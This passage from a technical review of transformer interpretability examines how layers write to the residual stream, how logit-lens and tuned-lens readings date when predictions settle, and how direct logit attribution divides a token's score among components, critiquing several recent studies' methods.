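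There is good evidence that the later layer responds to the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The model learns this effect during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer cancels the unsuitable ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, they counted the pairs of neighbouring layers whose vectors had a cosine below −0.1 at each token. Newlines averaged 12.4 such pairs and the word "sustainability" 7.6, while the marker that opens the text had none. The count rose by about one for each additional 1,000 tokens of context. This is consistent with the idea that context helps determine which features are kept, but it does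 not show that the cancelled vectors represented unsuitable features.

A layer may add a vector that the next layer partly removes, and unless the fixed map predicts the removal, both changes count as new content. Adding up each layer's contribution therefore overstates what the stream ends up with. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern of adding and removing. Since Oskin's models use the GPT-2 design, their measured share of new content may include less of it than that of newer models.

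### What a flexible map cannot predict

A fixed map leaves a little under half of the update unexplained in Oskin's models, by squared length. Some of that remainder may be re-expression that depends on the state. The local maps that Yoo fits around each state are meant to remove it. If $N(i)$ is the set of 64 states in a WikiText sample that are closest to $h_l^{(i)}$ by cosine similarity, the map for that state is

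$$T_i = \arg\min_T \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert h_{l+1}^{(j)} - T h_l^{(j)} \rVert^2$$

The leftover is $h_{l+1}^{(i)} - T_i h_l^{(i)}$. The main version limits the map to rank 64.

Sixty-four examples are too few to determine a matrix for a stream at least 512 numbers wide, so many maps fit the neighbours perfectly. The usual least-squares solution predicts a weighted combination of the neighbours' next states. A local map can therefore also predict the results of nonlinear computation, provided the layer does the same computation for similar states. For example, if a layer detects whether two features are both present, and all 64 neighbours have both, the map will predict the result almost perfectly. Yoo's leftover is therefore closer to the part of an update that is unusual among similar states than to everything the layer computed.

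Yoo replaced the real next state with the map's prediction and measured the change in the output as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Larger prediction errors correlated with larger output changes, strongly in the Pythia models and weakly in DistilGPT2. In two Mamba models, which combine information across positions without attention, the rank correlations were 0.61 and 0.87.

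A more flexible map changes the leftover. In Pythia-70M, errors shrank as Yoo allowed the linear maps a higher rank. Yoo also compared linear maps with small neural networks, grouping the cases by the size of the error:

| Size of error | Error, linear | Error, network | Output change, linear | Output change, network | Correlation, linear | Correlation, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
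| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Overall | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Where linear maps do worst, the networks reduce the error slightly, from 0.62 to 0.57 of the state's length, so some of the content that counts as new for a linear map does not for a network. In the easy cases the networks do worse, probably because they are harder to fit to a few examples. The measured amount of new content therefore depends on both the class of maps chosen and how well the researcher can fit them.

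The correlations mostly show that larger errors do more damage, as expected. Yoo doesn't report a control that adds random vectors with the same lengths as the leftovers. If the random vectors did much less damage, that would show that the leftovers' directions matter, not just their lengths.

The table contains some indirect evidence that an error's size does not determine its effect on the output. Among the largest errors, the linear maps' error is only about 9% greater than the networks', yet it changes the output three times as much. Within the same group, the size of the linear error hardly predicts its effect, with a correlation of 0.06. So some leftovers contain much more of what the output depends on than others of similar length, which undermines using the length of the leftover to measure how much important content a layer added.

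The output changes are also small. The overall average of 0.0036 for linear maps is about as large as the difference between giving an outcome a 50% and a 54% probability. Yoo concludes that functionally significant computation is concentrated in the leftover. Because replacing a single transition has such small effects, a safer conclusion is that the leftover contains some of this computation and that the later layers tolerate losing it at one transition.

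Yoo also describes the full update as "almost perfectly aligned" with the local map's prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The average linear error is 41% of the state's length, and Gahtan and colleagues found that a whole update in Pythia-160M averages only about half the state's length. In a model like that, an error this large would leave much of the update unexplained.

### What attention and feed-forward networks add

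New content can reach a position in two ways. Attention can bring it from an earlier position, or the feed-forward network can compute it from the state at the same position.

A feed-forward unit's contribution to a state $x$ is $g(r \cdot x)\,w$, where $r$ is the direction it responds to, $w$ is its fixed column and $g$ is the nonlinear function. According to Gahtan and colleagues, Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers as key-value memories in 2021 and 2022. The direction $r$ acts as a key that matches some pattern in the state, and $w$ is the value stored with it. For example, a unit might respond to states that represent the Eiffel Tower and add a vector that represents Paris. In that case, training has stored the association in the weights, and the update makes it available at the current token position.

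Oskin installed an association the model did not have, showing that a single unit can work this way. Choosing a spare unit's key and value from the model's own weights moved the target token from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the loss on other text by only a quarter of one percent. The experiment did not measure how much of a trained network's new content comes from such associations.

Oskin estimated how much context attention delivers in each layer. The method substitutes different tokens at one position and measures what fraction of a component's variation depends on that token rather than on the surrounding text. Attention channels take their values from the state before the layer's attention adds to it, and feed-forward units take their input afterwards. If the token accounts for a smaller fraction of the variation in the feed-forward units, the difference estimates how much context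 attention added.

In the baseline model, the first layer adds almost no context by this measure (0.01), and the second adds the most (0.54). The peak falls in the first half of the network in all six models Oskin tested, though its height ranges from 0.19 to 0.94. The early peak is consistent with the sharp drop in the length of attention's updates midway through Llama's layers. The estimate is rough because the channels and units respond to different directions, so their token shares could differ even if attention added nothing.

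Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on the updates themselves to find out what they contain. They built short sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA. They trained each classifier to identify the pattern in sequences from one vocabulary, then tested it on sequences from the other. Accuracy was highest for updates from the middle layers, where the identity of the visible token was harder to recover.

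This is good evidence that middle-layer updates contain abstract information about the pattern. The information may not be new at those layers, because a classifier could also read a rule from an update that only re-expresses what was already in the state. A better test of new content would be to train the same classifiers on only the part of each update that a fixed map fails to predict.

### Naming what components write

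Oskin also tried to identify what each of the baseline model's 46,080 components writes. For each of 1.5 million predictions, Oskin found the components that contributed most to the predicted token's score, then collected the tokens that each component helped to produce. This method doesn't interpret a component's weights directly.

A component gets a name if it passes two tests. It must be among the strongest contributors to a prediction at least 20 times, and its tokens must belong together more than a random set of equally common tokens would, judged by how words occur in the training text. With the widest definition of a strong contributor, 57.2% of components pass the first test and 84.3% of those pass the second, so the method names 48.2% of all components. Counting only the top five contributors to each prediction lowers this to 29.5%.

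The components' labels are mostly grammatical categories. One component might promote negated auxiliary verbs, and another might promote first names or units of measurement. Only about 0.1% of components write a single token.

Each name comes with the share of the push towards a token that the component usually supplies. Oskin checked these shares by deleting components and measuring the damage to the prediction. The damage was about a third of a logit for components credited with less than 5% of the push, about four fifths of a logit for those with 5 to 15%, and more than two logits for those above 15%. The correlation between credited share and damage was 0.60. The names are therefore informative about what the components do, but the credited shares account for only about 36% of the variation in damage. Other components partly compensate for a deletion, which probably explains some of the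 rest.

These names describe commitment to an output better than they describe new content in general. A component gets a name only if it directly raises the scores of predicted tokens, and such components are concentrated near the output. The share of feed-forward units that pass the first test rises from 1 or 2% in the first layers to about half by layer eight and 95% in the last. An early-layer unit that adds something important for later layers would usually remain unnamed. A name also doesn't show that the content is new, because a late unit may be converting an answer already in the stream.

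### Which later components can use a write

Content that lies off the output directions affects the prediction only if later layers respond to it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the weights to estimate which components could respond to which writes. If $W$ is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and $R$ the matrix with which a later one reads from it, their coupling is

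$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\, \lVert W \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two feed-forward units, this is the absolute cosine between the column that one adds and the direction that the other responds to. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average exactly $1/d$, which corresponds to a coupling of about 0.036 in a stream of width 768.

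Across seven models, 70 to 89% of pairs of attention heads were far from this chance level. Some pairs were strongly coupled, and others were less coupled than chance, as if training had kept their directions apart. Many of the connections span several layers, so even if the next layer doesn't use a vector, a much later layer may.

The map shows which connections the weights allow, not which ones a model uses on a given text. It also compares the vector as written with the direction a later component reads, so it covers only what the skip connection delivers unchanged. Oskin's results suggest that the choice of coordinates matters. When Oskin scored one component's writes with the unembedding and another's reads in the coordinates of its own layer, the correlation between the scores was −0.02. Scoring both in the reader's coordinates raised it to 0.28.

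Wang tested the map on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Wang pooled the couplings of all heads to identify a two-dimensional part of the stream. Deleting it removed 82 to 96% of this ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that a small amount of written content can have a large effect if the right components read it. Two dimensions would barely affect the length of an update, its cosine with the state, or the size of what a map leaves unexplained.

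## At which layer a prediction can be read

An early layer may write a vector that matters a great deal but doesn't point towards any token. Commitment, the movement of the state towards the token the model will predict, is easier to look for. Researchers decode the state after each layer into a ranked list of next tokens and check at which layer the final prediction reaches the top. When they decode with the model's own output step, this usually happens only in the last third of the layers. A trained decoder often ranks the same token first much earlier, so the measured depth depends heavily on the choice of decoder.

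### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\, \text{Norm}(h_l)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the decoded predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that decoding after layer $l$ amounts to setting every later update to zero. The reading is therefore exactly what the model would output at that position if it skipped all the layers above $l$.

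Zero may be a poor stand-in for the missing updates. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the unembedding has adapted to that vector, and a state without it is unlike anything the unembedding normally receives. Content may also lie along different directions in earlier layers. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $M_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ for each layer:

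$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(M_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts $M_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence between the decoded distribution and the model's own final distribution. The unembedding stays fixed.

Belrose and colleagues found serious failures of the logit lens in models other than GPT-2. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The logit lens also systematically favored some tokens. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities in GPT-Neo-2.7B were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's final ones at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted text better.

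### The settling layer

Let $\hat{v}_l$ be the top token decoded after layer $l$. The settling layer is the first layer from which the top token equals the final prediction and stays so:

$$l^* = \min\{\, l : \hat{v}_{k} = \hat{v}_{L} \text{ for all } k \ge l \,\}$$

Here is a made-up trace for an eight-layer model that continues "The Statue of Liberty is located in" with "New":

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
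|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | in | in | Liberty | New | the | America | New | New |
| Tuned lens | the | the | a | New | New | New | New | New |

The logit lens gives a settling layer of 7. "New" also ranked first after layer 4 but then dropped, so a researcher who records the first time it ranks first would report 4. The tuned lens gives layer 4 under either rule, although both rows decode the same states.

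The settling layer also doesn't reflect how close the top tokens' probabilities are. If "America" has a probability of 0.31 after layer 6 and "New" has 0.30, a tiny update in layer 7 is enough to swap them. The settling layer shows when the top-ranked token stopped changing, but not how much each layer contributed to that outcome.

### Depths measured with the logit lens

In Oskin's five usable GPT-2-sized models, the settling layer averages 9.2. About 84% of positions settle in layers 8 to 11, and 39% settle only at the last layer. These shares total more than 100%, so layers 8 to 11 must include the last layer, which means Oskin numbers the twelve layers from 0 to 11. The average is therefore just past the tenth layer, about 84% of the way up.

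The logit lens shows what the model would output without the later layers, so skipping the last layer would change the top token on 39% of predictions.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured the settling layer in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters while they generated text from nine prompts. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled 87% of the way up through the layers. If settling layers were spread evenly, 25% of tokens would settle in the top quarter, so tokens in Llama-3.1-8B settle only slightly late.

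Llama-3.1-8B was the only model in the set without further training after pretraining, which may explain its low figure, but repetition is another possible reason. Hu always took the most likely next token, which can make a model repeat itself, and one Llama run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different ones. Repeated text is easy to predict, so predictions for it may settle early. But gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself heavily in some runs, and its predictions still settled latest, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

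Because predictions settle in late layers, a model can save only a limited amount of computation by stopping early. In Hu's dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the layers above the average settling layer hold only 7 to 24% of the parameters.

The rest of the distribution changes at other depths. Hu found that the decoded distribution spreads out and then concentrates on fewer tokens around the middle of the network, before the top token settles. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) computed the settling layer for each of the five highest-ranked tokens and found that they settle in order of rank. It stopped at five because, in some models, lower-ranked tokens settle before the end of the network at fewer than 5% of positions.

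Csordás and colleagues used two more gradual measures on Llama 3.1 70B: the KL divergence between the logit-lens distribution and the final one, and the overlap between their top five tokens. Over ten maths problems, the divergence starts to drop and the overlap starts to rise sharply near the middle of the network, at about the depth where the layers' relative updates shrink. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token. The curves alone can't establish this, because they would look much the same if the model had computed the prediction earlier and only began to move it onto the output directions halfway through the network.

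### What trained decoders find in early layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models and described the pattern as "Guess-then-Refine". In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens decoded after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top tokens changed by the last layer. When the early top token was rare, it nearly always changed.

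The layer also depended on the kind of token. In two 32-layer models, words like "the" first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled three-token answers (such as "New York City"), the first, second and third tokens first ranked top at around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers.

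There is a simpler explanation for why common words can be read early. If the decoder outputs "the" by default, it will be right at early layers whenever the final prediction is "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded when each token reached the top rank for the last time and found a similar ordering, but a default token that is never displaced would also reach the top early by this measure. The multi-token answers are better evidence because "York" is not a common token overall, but becomes easy to predict once "New" is in the text.

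"Guess" may also be the wrong word for the early readings. A decoder trained to match the final distribution has to rank some token first, and a common token is the best choice when the state contains little about the context. The decoder would do this even if no later layer used anything like a guess. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the decoder was simply inflating common tokens. Its average probabilities matched the model's final ones, and when they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent early reading. These checks suggest that early states contain little context, but they don't show that the model makes provisional predictions. With the logit lens instead of the trained decoder, most of the early top tokens came from outside the 1,000 most common.

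*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* trained the same kind of decoder on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and used the decoders' matrices to divide the layers into phases. For each layer, it took the directions that the matrix corrects most strongly and measured how similar they were to those of the next layer. From layer to layer, this similarity rises, stays fairly level, and then falls. The paper interprets these three phases as introducing candidate tokens, raising one above the others, and writing that token along the output directions.

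| Phase | Average share of layers | How often the trained decoder's top token is the final one | How often the logit lens's is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding candidates | 20% | about 30% at layer 1 | about 1% |
| Raising one candidate | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Writing the winner | 21% | rises further | 30–50% |

In deeper models, the middle phase takes up most of the additional layers. The number of phases is less informative, because the method always places one boundary in each half of the curve, which gives three phases. The paper describes its evidence as only correlational.

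The 30% at layer 1 fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that later layers replace 60 to 80% of early top tokens. As they point out, an early state hasn't been through enough attention layers to gather much context, so a decoder at this depth may mostly be using the current token to predict a likely successor. The 30% therefore doesn't require the model to have seeded any candidates.

### Other coordinates or unfinished computation

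The main objection to late settling is that the prediction may only seem to settle late because earlier states represent it in different coordinates. In the middle phase, the trained decoder recovers the final token at up to 56% of positions, while the logit lens recovers it at no more than 10%. We'd expect such a gap if the prediction were already present along other directions. With Oskin's 29° turn per layer, a fixed reading direction could fail quickly. If the turns all continued in the same plane, only about 5% of a feature's length would lie along its original direction after three layers.

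Defenders of the late reading can reply that the logit lens correctly shows when the model has written its answer onto the output directions. The model has to do this at some layer, because the unembedding cannot use a token that only some other matrix could extract. This is a good defence of the measurement, but it doesn't show that the model works out its answer only in the late layers.

A trained decoder could err in the opposite direction by doing computation that the model does only in later layers. Suppose the state after layer 4 represents the Statue of Liberty but not yet its location. The decoder's matrix could learn to map the statue's direction to the output direction for "New", and the decoder would then predict "New" before the model had retrieved the location. In a stream of width 4,096, the matrix has almost 17 million entries, so it could store many such associations.

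Belrose and colleagues have two replies. They train the decoder to match the model's own output distribution instead of the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for predicting better than the model. They also tested whether the decoder uses the same content as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they found the directions whose removal most changed the decoder's output, then removed the same directions from the running model. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the decoder's output also influenced the model's.

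Neither reply fully resolves the worry. The training target stops the decoder from learning more than the whole model has, but it also trains the decoder to do early what later layers would do anyway. The causal test has a similar gap, because the statue's direction would affect both the decoder's output and the model's even if only the decoder had computed the location. Belrose and colleagues also compared how the two outputs changed after the same intervention. The changes were less similar at earlier layers, where the two lenses' outputs differ most.

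Some outside evidence favors the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues compared each example's settling layer with the point in training at which Pythia-12B's answer to it stopped changing. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of them, detecting duplicate questions, the tuned lens gave 0.59 and the logit lens gave −0.34. So the settling layers it finds track something about difficulty, but a decoder that could itself complete only the easy examples would also produce a positive correlation.

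More powerful decoders would presumably recover the prediction at even earlier layers. A decoder as capable as the model and with access to every position could recover it before layer 1, because the input text already determines the prediction. The layer at which a prediction becomes recoverable therefore depends on the decoder.

### When later layers can no longer change the answer

A prediction is recoverable when a chosen decoder can extract it, in output form when the logit lens ranks it first, and fixed when the later layers can no longer change it. In the made-up trace, the tuned lens can recover "New" from layer 4 onward, and "New" stays in output form from layer 7 onward. Neither reading shows when the prediction became fixed, because that depends on what the remaining layers would do with a different state or context.

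Jacopin (2026) argues in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that small transformers commit to their answers early. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer, certain attention heads sustain it, and no later layer corrects it.

Jacopin tested 89 pairs of factual prompts on Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, replacing the states at the subject of one prompt with those from the other, four layers at a time. This changed 22.5% of answers in layers 0 to 3, 17.6% in layers 8 to 11, and none of 596 in layers 12 to 15. Jacopin concludes that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12.

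The result supports only the conclusion that, by layer 12, the answer no longer depends on the states at the subject's position, probably because attention has already copied the needed information to the position where the model answers. The last four layers could still process that information extensively. This explains how an answer can stop depending on the states at the subject's position well before the logit lens shows that it has settled.

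Jacopin also tested irreversibility directly, in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin gave the model an unfinished rhyming verse and added a feature for "around" from layer 22 onwards, which raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.457. Adding a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength, left "back" at a probability of about 0.00001, while the probability of "around" rose slightly to 0.509.

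This is weak evidence that the model cannot revise its decision. Jacopin kept adding "around" in the same layers as "back", so the test compares two injections rather than an injection and the model's own decision. Jacopin doesn't report whether adding "back" this late has any effect without the competing "around". The paper also stresses that an attention head in layer 21 did not respond to the correction, but the correction was added in layers 23 to 25 and could not have affected an earlier layer.

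However, Jacopin also found that skipping Gemma's last two layers raised the number of couplets it completed with a rhyme from 2 of 10 to 8 of 10. Those layers therefore seem to replace rhymes that the model would otherwise have produced, though ten couplets is a very small sample. Jacopin accepts that any persistence might be a general property of residual streams rather than the result of a dedicated mechanism.

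Gupta and colleagues ran a better test of when an answer becomes fixed, one that doesn't use a lens. They took the state at the answering position of a sentiment question, whose options are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer of a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they did this at an early layer, the model still output a letter. At a late layer, it output "positive" or "negative", so the remaining layers could no longer recover the right kind of answer from the rest of the prompt.

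In three of the four models, this change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B it did not, partly because near misses such as "neutral" took some of the top places. The agreement in the other three models is encouraging for the tuned lens, but the swap shows only when the set of possible answers became fixed. A swap between two multiple-choice questions with different correct letters would show when the model's choice among those answers became fixed.

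### Commitment across generated tokens

A model that writes out some reasoning before its answer can also commit in a different sense, by favoring one answer many tokens before stating it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the main task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in a five-line response ending in a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with each answer:

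$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

They date the commitment to the first token at which $\delta_t$ favors the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and the favored answer never changes afterward. In three versions of the parity task, the commitment came on average 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict, in responses where the verdict began after 41 to 54 tokens. In a task that compared two sums, it came 31 tokens before the verdict.

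The definition counts only tokens before the verdict, so the lead is always positive and only its length is informative. That length depends on the format. A stricter replication, in which every verdict could be identified automatically, gave shorter leads. An early preference could also follow from intermediate results the model had already written.

The measure tracks the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On the comparison task, the model was right only 84% of the time, but the answer it favored just before the verdict always matched the one it gave. Zhang and colleagues could shift $\delta_t$ slightly by adding vectors to the residual stream, but this did not reliably change the final answer, so they don't claim that the preference they measure controls the answer.

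Each $\delta_t$ comes from complete runs through all the layers, so it contains no information about depth. A model could favor "yes" 20 tokens in advance even if its prediction of each token, up to and including "yes", settles only at the last layer.

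## How the layers write the answer

Decoding the state after each layer shows when the predicted token reaches the top of the ranking, but not which layers raised its score. Direct logit attribution estimates each layer's contribution by dividing the token's final score among the components that wrote to the stream. In Oskin's GPT-2-sized models, it attributes nearly all of the score to the last few feed-forward networks. It is harder to establish whether those networks compute the answer or only convert something already in the stream.

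### Dividing a token's score among components

The final state is a sum of vectors, so without the final normalization, a token's logit would split exactly into one contribution per vector. In layer normalization, we can subtract each vector's mean separately because the operation is linear, and the gains $\gamma$ are fixed. Only the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ prevents an exact split, because $\sigma$ depends on the complete final state.

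Direct logit attribution keeps $\sigma$ at the value it had in the run. Suppose component $j$ adds $a_j c_j$ to the stream, where $c_j$ is its fixed column of $d$ numbers and $a_j$ is how much of that column it adds on this text. Its contribution to the score of token $t$ is

$$\kappa_j = \frac{a_j}{\sigma}\,\big(\gamma \odot (w_t - \bar{w})\big) \cdot (c_j - \bar{c}_j)$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average row of the unembedding matrix and $\bar{c}_j$ is the mean of the column's coordinates. The contributions of all the components, plus that of the embedding, add up exactly to the amount by which the token's logit exceeds the average logit.

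Subtracting the average row matters in practice. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) point out that the raw logit of a predicted token in GPT-2 is around −100, which is uninformative by itself because only differences between logits affect the prediction. They tested an established attribution method by deleting input tokens in order of credit and checking whether the prediction worsened more when highly credited tokens were deleted first. The method passed on 99% of sentences when used to explain the logit relative to the average, but on only 6% when used to explain the raw logit. For tasks with an obvious rival answer, researchers can subtract the rival's row instead, so that $\kappa_j$ measures the contribution to the gap between the two tokens' logits.

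### What the fixed normalization hides

Suppose the final state is (3, 4), where the first axis is the predicted token's output direction and the second axis affects no token's score. If normalization divides the state by its length, 5, the predicted token's score is 0.6. Direct logit attribution assigns no effect to the component that wrote the 4. But without that component, the state would be (3, 0), normalization would divide by 3, and the score would be 1. The component lowers the score from 1 to 0.6 and shrinks every other token's score by the same factor, so it makes the model less confident without changing the ranking. Entropy neurons affect the output in this way.

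The same effect makes it hard to check the credits by removing components. In Oskin's GPT-2 sample, the predicted token's raw logit is typically about −78. If removing a component made the divisor 10% smaller, that logit would move to about −87, even if the token's lead over its rivals had hardly changed. Oskin therefore measures damage by the margin, the gap between the predicted token and its strongest rival. In GPT-2, the raw logit and the margin moved in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases.

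The margin cancels any shift that all the logits share, but not the rescaling. A divisor that is 10% smaller makes every gap about 11% larger, so the sign of the margin is more reliable than its size.

The newer models OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. As a further approximation, Oskin also holds the divisors used in that normalization at their measured values. Each divisor depends on everything its sublayer computed, so the credit assigned to a single unit leaves out its effect on how much the sublayer's other units add to the stream.

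### Whether the layers add the answer or turn it into place

Oskin argues that layers 8 to 11, the last four of the twelve, add the answer. In the same test used for layers 1 to 6, the best single rotation explains only 0.38 of the change across these layers. By Oskin's measure, 64% of the final state is at right angles to the rotated earlier state. The state also becomes 1.74 times as long, whereas a rotation doesn't change length. As a control, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the same procedure recovered it with a score of 1.00.

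This is good evidence that the last layers don't simply rotate the whole state. But the three figures do not rule out that these layers convert earlier content with another kind of linear map, such as one that stretches some directions much more than others.

Suppose every state before the last layers is (±30, ±1), with all four combinations of signs equally common. The sign of the second coordinate already determines the answer, but the coordinate is too small to affect the prediction. The last layers multiply it by 43 and leave the first coordinate alone, so (30, 1) becomes (30, 43). These layers add no information, and multiplying by one fixed matrix turns each old state into the new one exactly.

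The best-fitting rotation leaves these states unchanged. It explains 36% of the squared length of the final states, the other 64% is at right angles to the earlier states, and the states become 1.75 times as long. These figures nearly match Oskin's, even though the answer was in the stream from the start. The example is extreme, but if the amplification is spread over four layers, each layer has to multiply the coordinate by only about 2.6. Real layers may well combine such amplification with new computation, and these measurements cannot show how much of each occurs.

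The scores also describe the whole state, and the answer may be only a small part of it. Oskin built a fixed 90° rotation into another set of models. Across that point, including what the surrounding layers wrote, the best rotation again explained about 0.38 of the change, even though a rotation had certainly taken place. A low score therefore means that the layers wrote a lot, but they may also have rotated the old content.

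Oskin has better support for the narrower claim that the gradual turn of the concept directions does not bring the answer to the output directions. As the concept directions turn through the earlier layers, the stream's angle to the output directions stays about the same.

A more direct test would be to fit an unrestricted matrix from the states before layer 8 to the final states, then measure on new text how much of the movement towards the predicted token the matrix accounts for. Oskin tested only rotations for this purpose. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin also split each layer's write into the part a fixed map predicts and the remainder, and compared both with the output directions of all tokens. Beyond the first quarter of the network, neither part was typically closer to any token's direction than expected by chance, so the comparison could not show which part carries the answer.

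Trained decoders recover the final token from earlier states much more often than the logit lens does, which is some indirect evidence for conversion. Some of that difference may come from associations the decoder itself learned, but linear conversion remains a realistic explanation for many predictions.

"Added" and "turned" are hard to separate, partly because layers only ever add to the stream, so even a perfect rotation of the content would arrive as an addition. A feed-forward network also works only from the state at its own position, so if the last feed-forward networks write the answer, the information that determines it must already have reached that position. Oskin's results show that the commitment comes late and is not a rigid rotation, but they don't show how much of it is transported and how much is new.

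### Which layers write the answer

Oskin added up the contributions within each sublayer. The last few feed-forward networks supply almost all of the predicted token's score, and the final one supplies about a third of the total. The token embedding and the attention sublayers contribute almost nothing.

The directions of the writes fit this result. In layers 1 to 7, the angle between a sublayer's decoded output and the model's final logits averages about 85° for both attention and the feed-forward networks. In the last layers, the angle stays near 82° for attention but falls to an average of 64° for the feed-forward networks, reaching about 55° at the output.

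Although attention's total contribution is nearly zero, 27% of the individual components that Oskin listed as contributing most to a prediction in the same design were attention channels. Both can be true because a sublayer's total is a sum of positive and negative contributions, so some channels can push towards the answer even though attention as a whole doesn't. If some channels contribute 5 and others −5, the total is zero, but a list of the largest positive contributions would still include the first group. The listed attention channels may also each contribute less than the listed feed-forward units.

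### How writes that miss the answer add up to it

A write of length 1 that is 55° away from the final logits has a component of length 0.57 along them and a larger one, of length 0.82, at right angles to them. A sum of such writes can still point close to the final logits if the components along them reinforce one another and the components at right angles don't.

The useful parts of four writes like this add up to 2.29. If their other parts all pointed the same way, those would add up to 3.28, and the total would still be 55° off. If the other parts pointed in unrelated directions, their expected combined length would be 1.64, and the total would be about 36° off. In Oskin's models, the other parts cancel further, and by the last write their combined length has fallen to 0.18 times what unrelated directions would produce. At that level, the total of the four writes would be about 7° off.

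However, some of this cancellation follows from the method. Oskin measures the angles from the model's own final logits, which are the sum of the writes and the embedding. In any set of vectors, even a random one, the components at right angles to the sum cancel exactly. The figure of 0.18 is less surprising if it was calculated using an answer direction close to that of the final logits. But the definition does not guarantee that most of the useful parts come from the last feed-forward networks.

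Measurements on single components are more convincing because they use the output direction of one token and include a control. In the baseline model, a typical strong contributor has a cosine of 0.07 with the direction that would raise the predicted token's score. Oskin found that the same vectors have a cosine of about zero with the direction for a different prediction's token, so this small alignment is at least partly specific to the predicted token. Adding up the contributors, strongest first, raises the cosine to 0.45, about three times that of the best single contributor.

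The contributors are almost perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of 0.004. If 53 perpendicular vectors of equal length each had a cosine of 0.07 with a direction, their sum would have a cosine of $0.07\sqrt{53}$, or about 0.51, with that direction. The measured cosine is a little lower, at 0.45, which Oskin attributes to differences in the contributors' strength, since the largest terms dominate the sum. So a prediction can be much more specific than anything a single component writes.

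A one-layer model shows this without any approximation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes a transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, so its logits are exact sums. The model correctly completes the all-capitals word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", although no path through the model ranks "E" first:

| Path to the output | Token it favors most |
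|---|---|
| Directly from the current token and its position | " Mrs" |
| Through attention | "ely" |
| Through the feed-forward network | "ATION" |
| Sum of all three | "E" |

Every path gives "E" a fairly high score, while their favorites differ, so the sum selects "E".

The same model shows that a large contribution isn't always useful. The strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The note calls such connections interference weights. They arise because the model sends many more connections through the stream than its width can keep separate. They usually do little harm because other paths outweigh them. When the researchers wrote out every connection explicitly and removed the 70% with the least effect on the output, the model's loss rose by only 0.01.

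### Three ways to count the components behind a prediction

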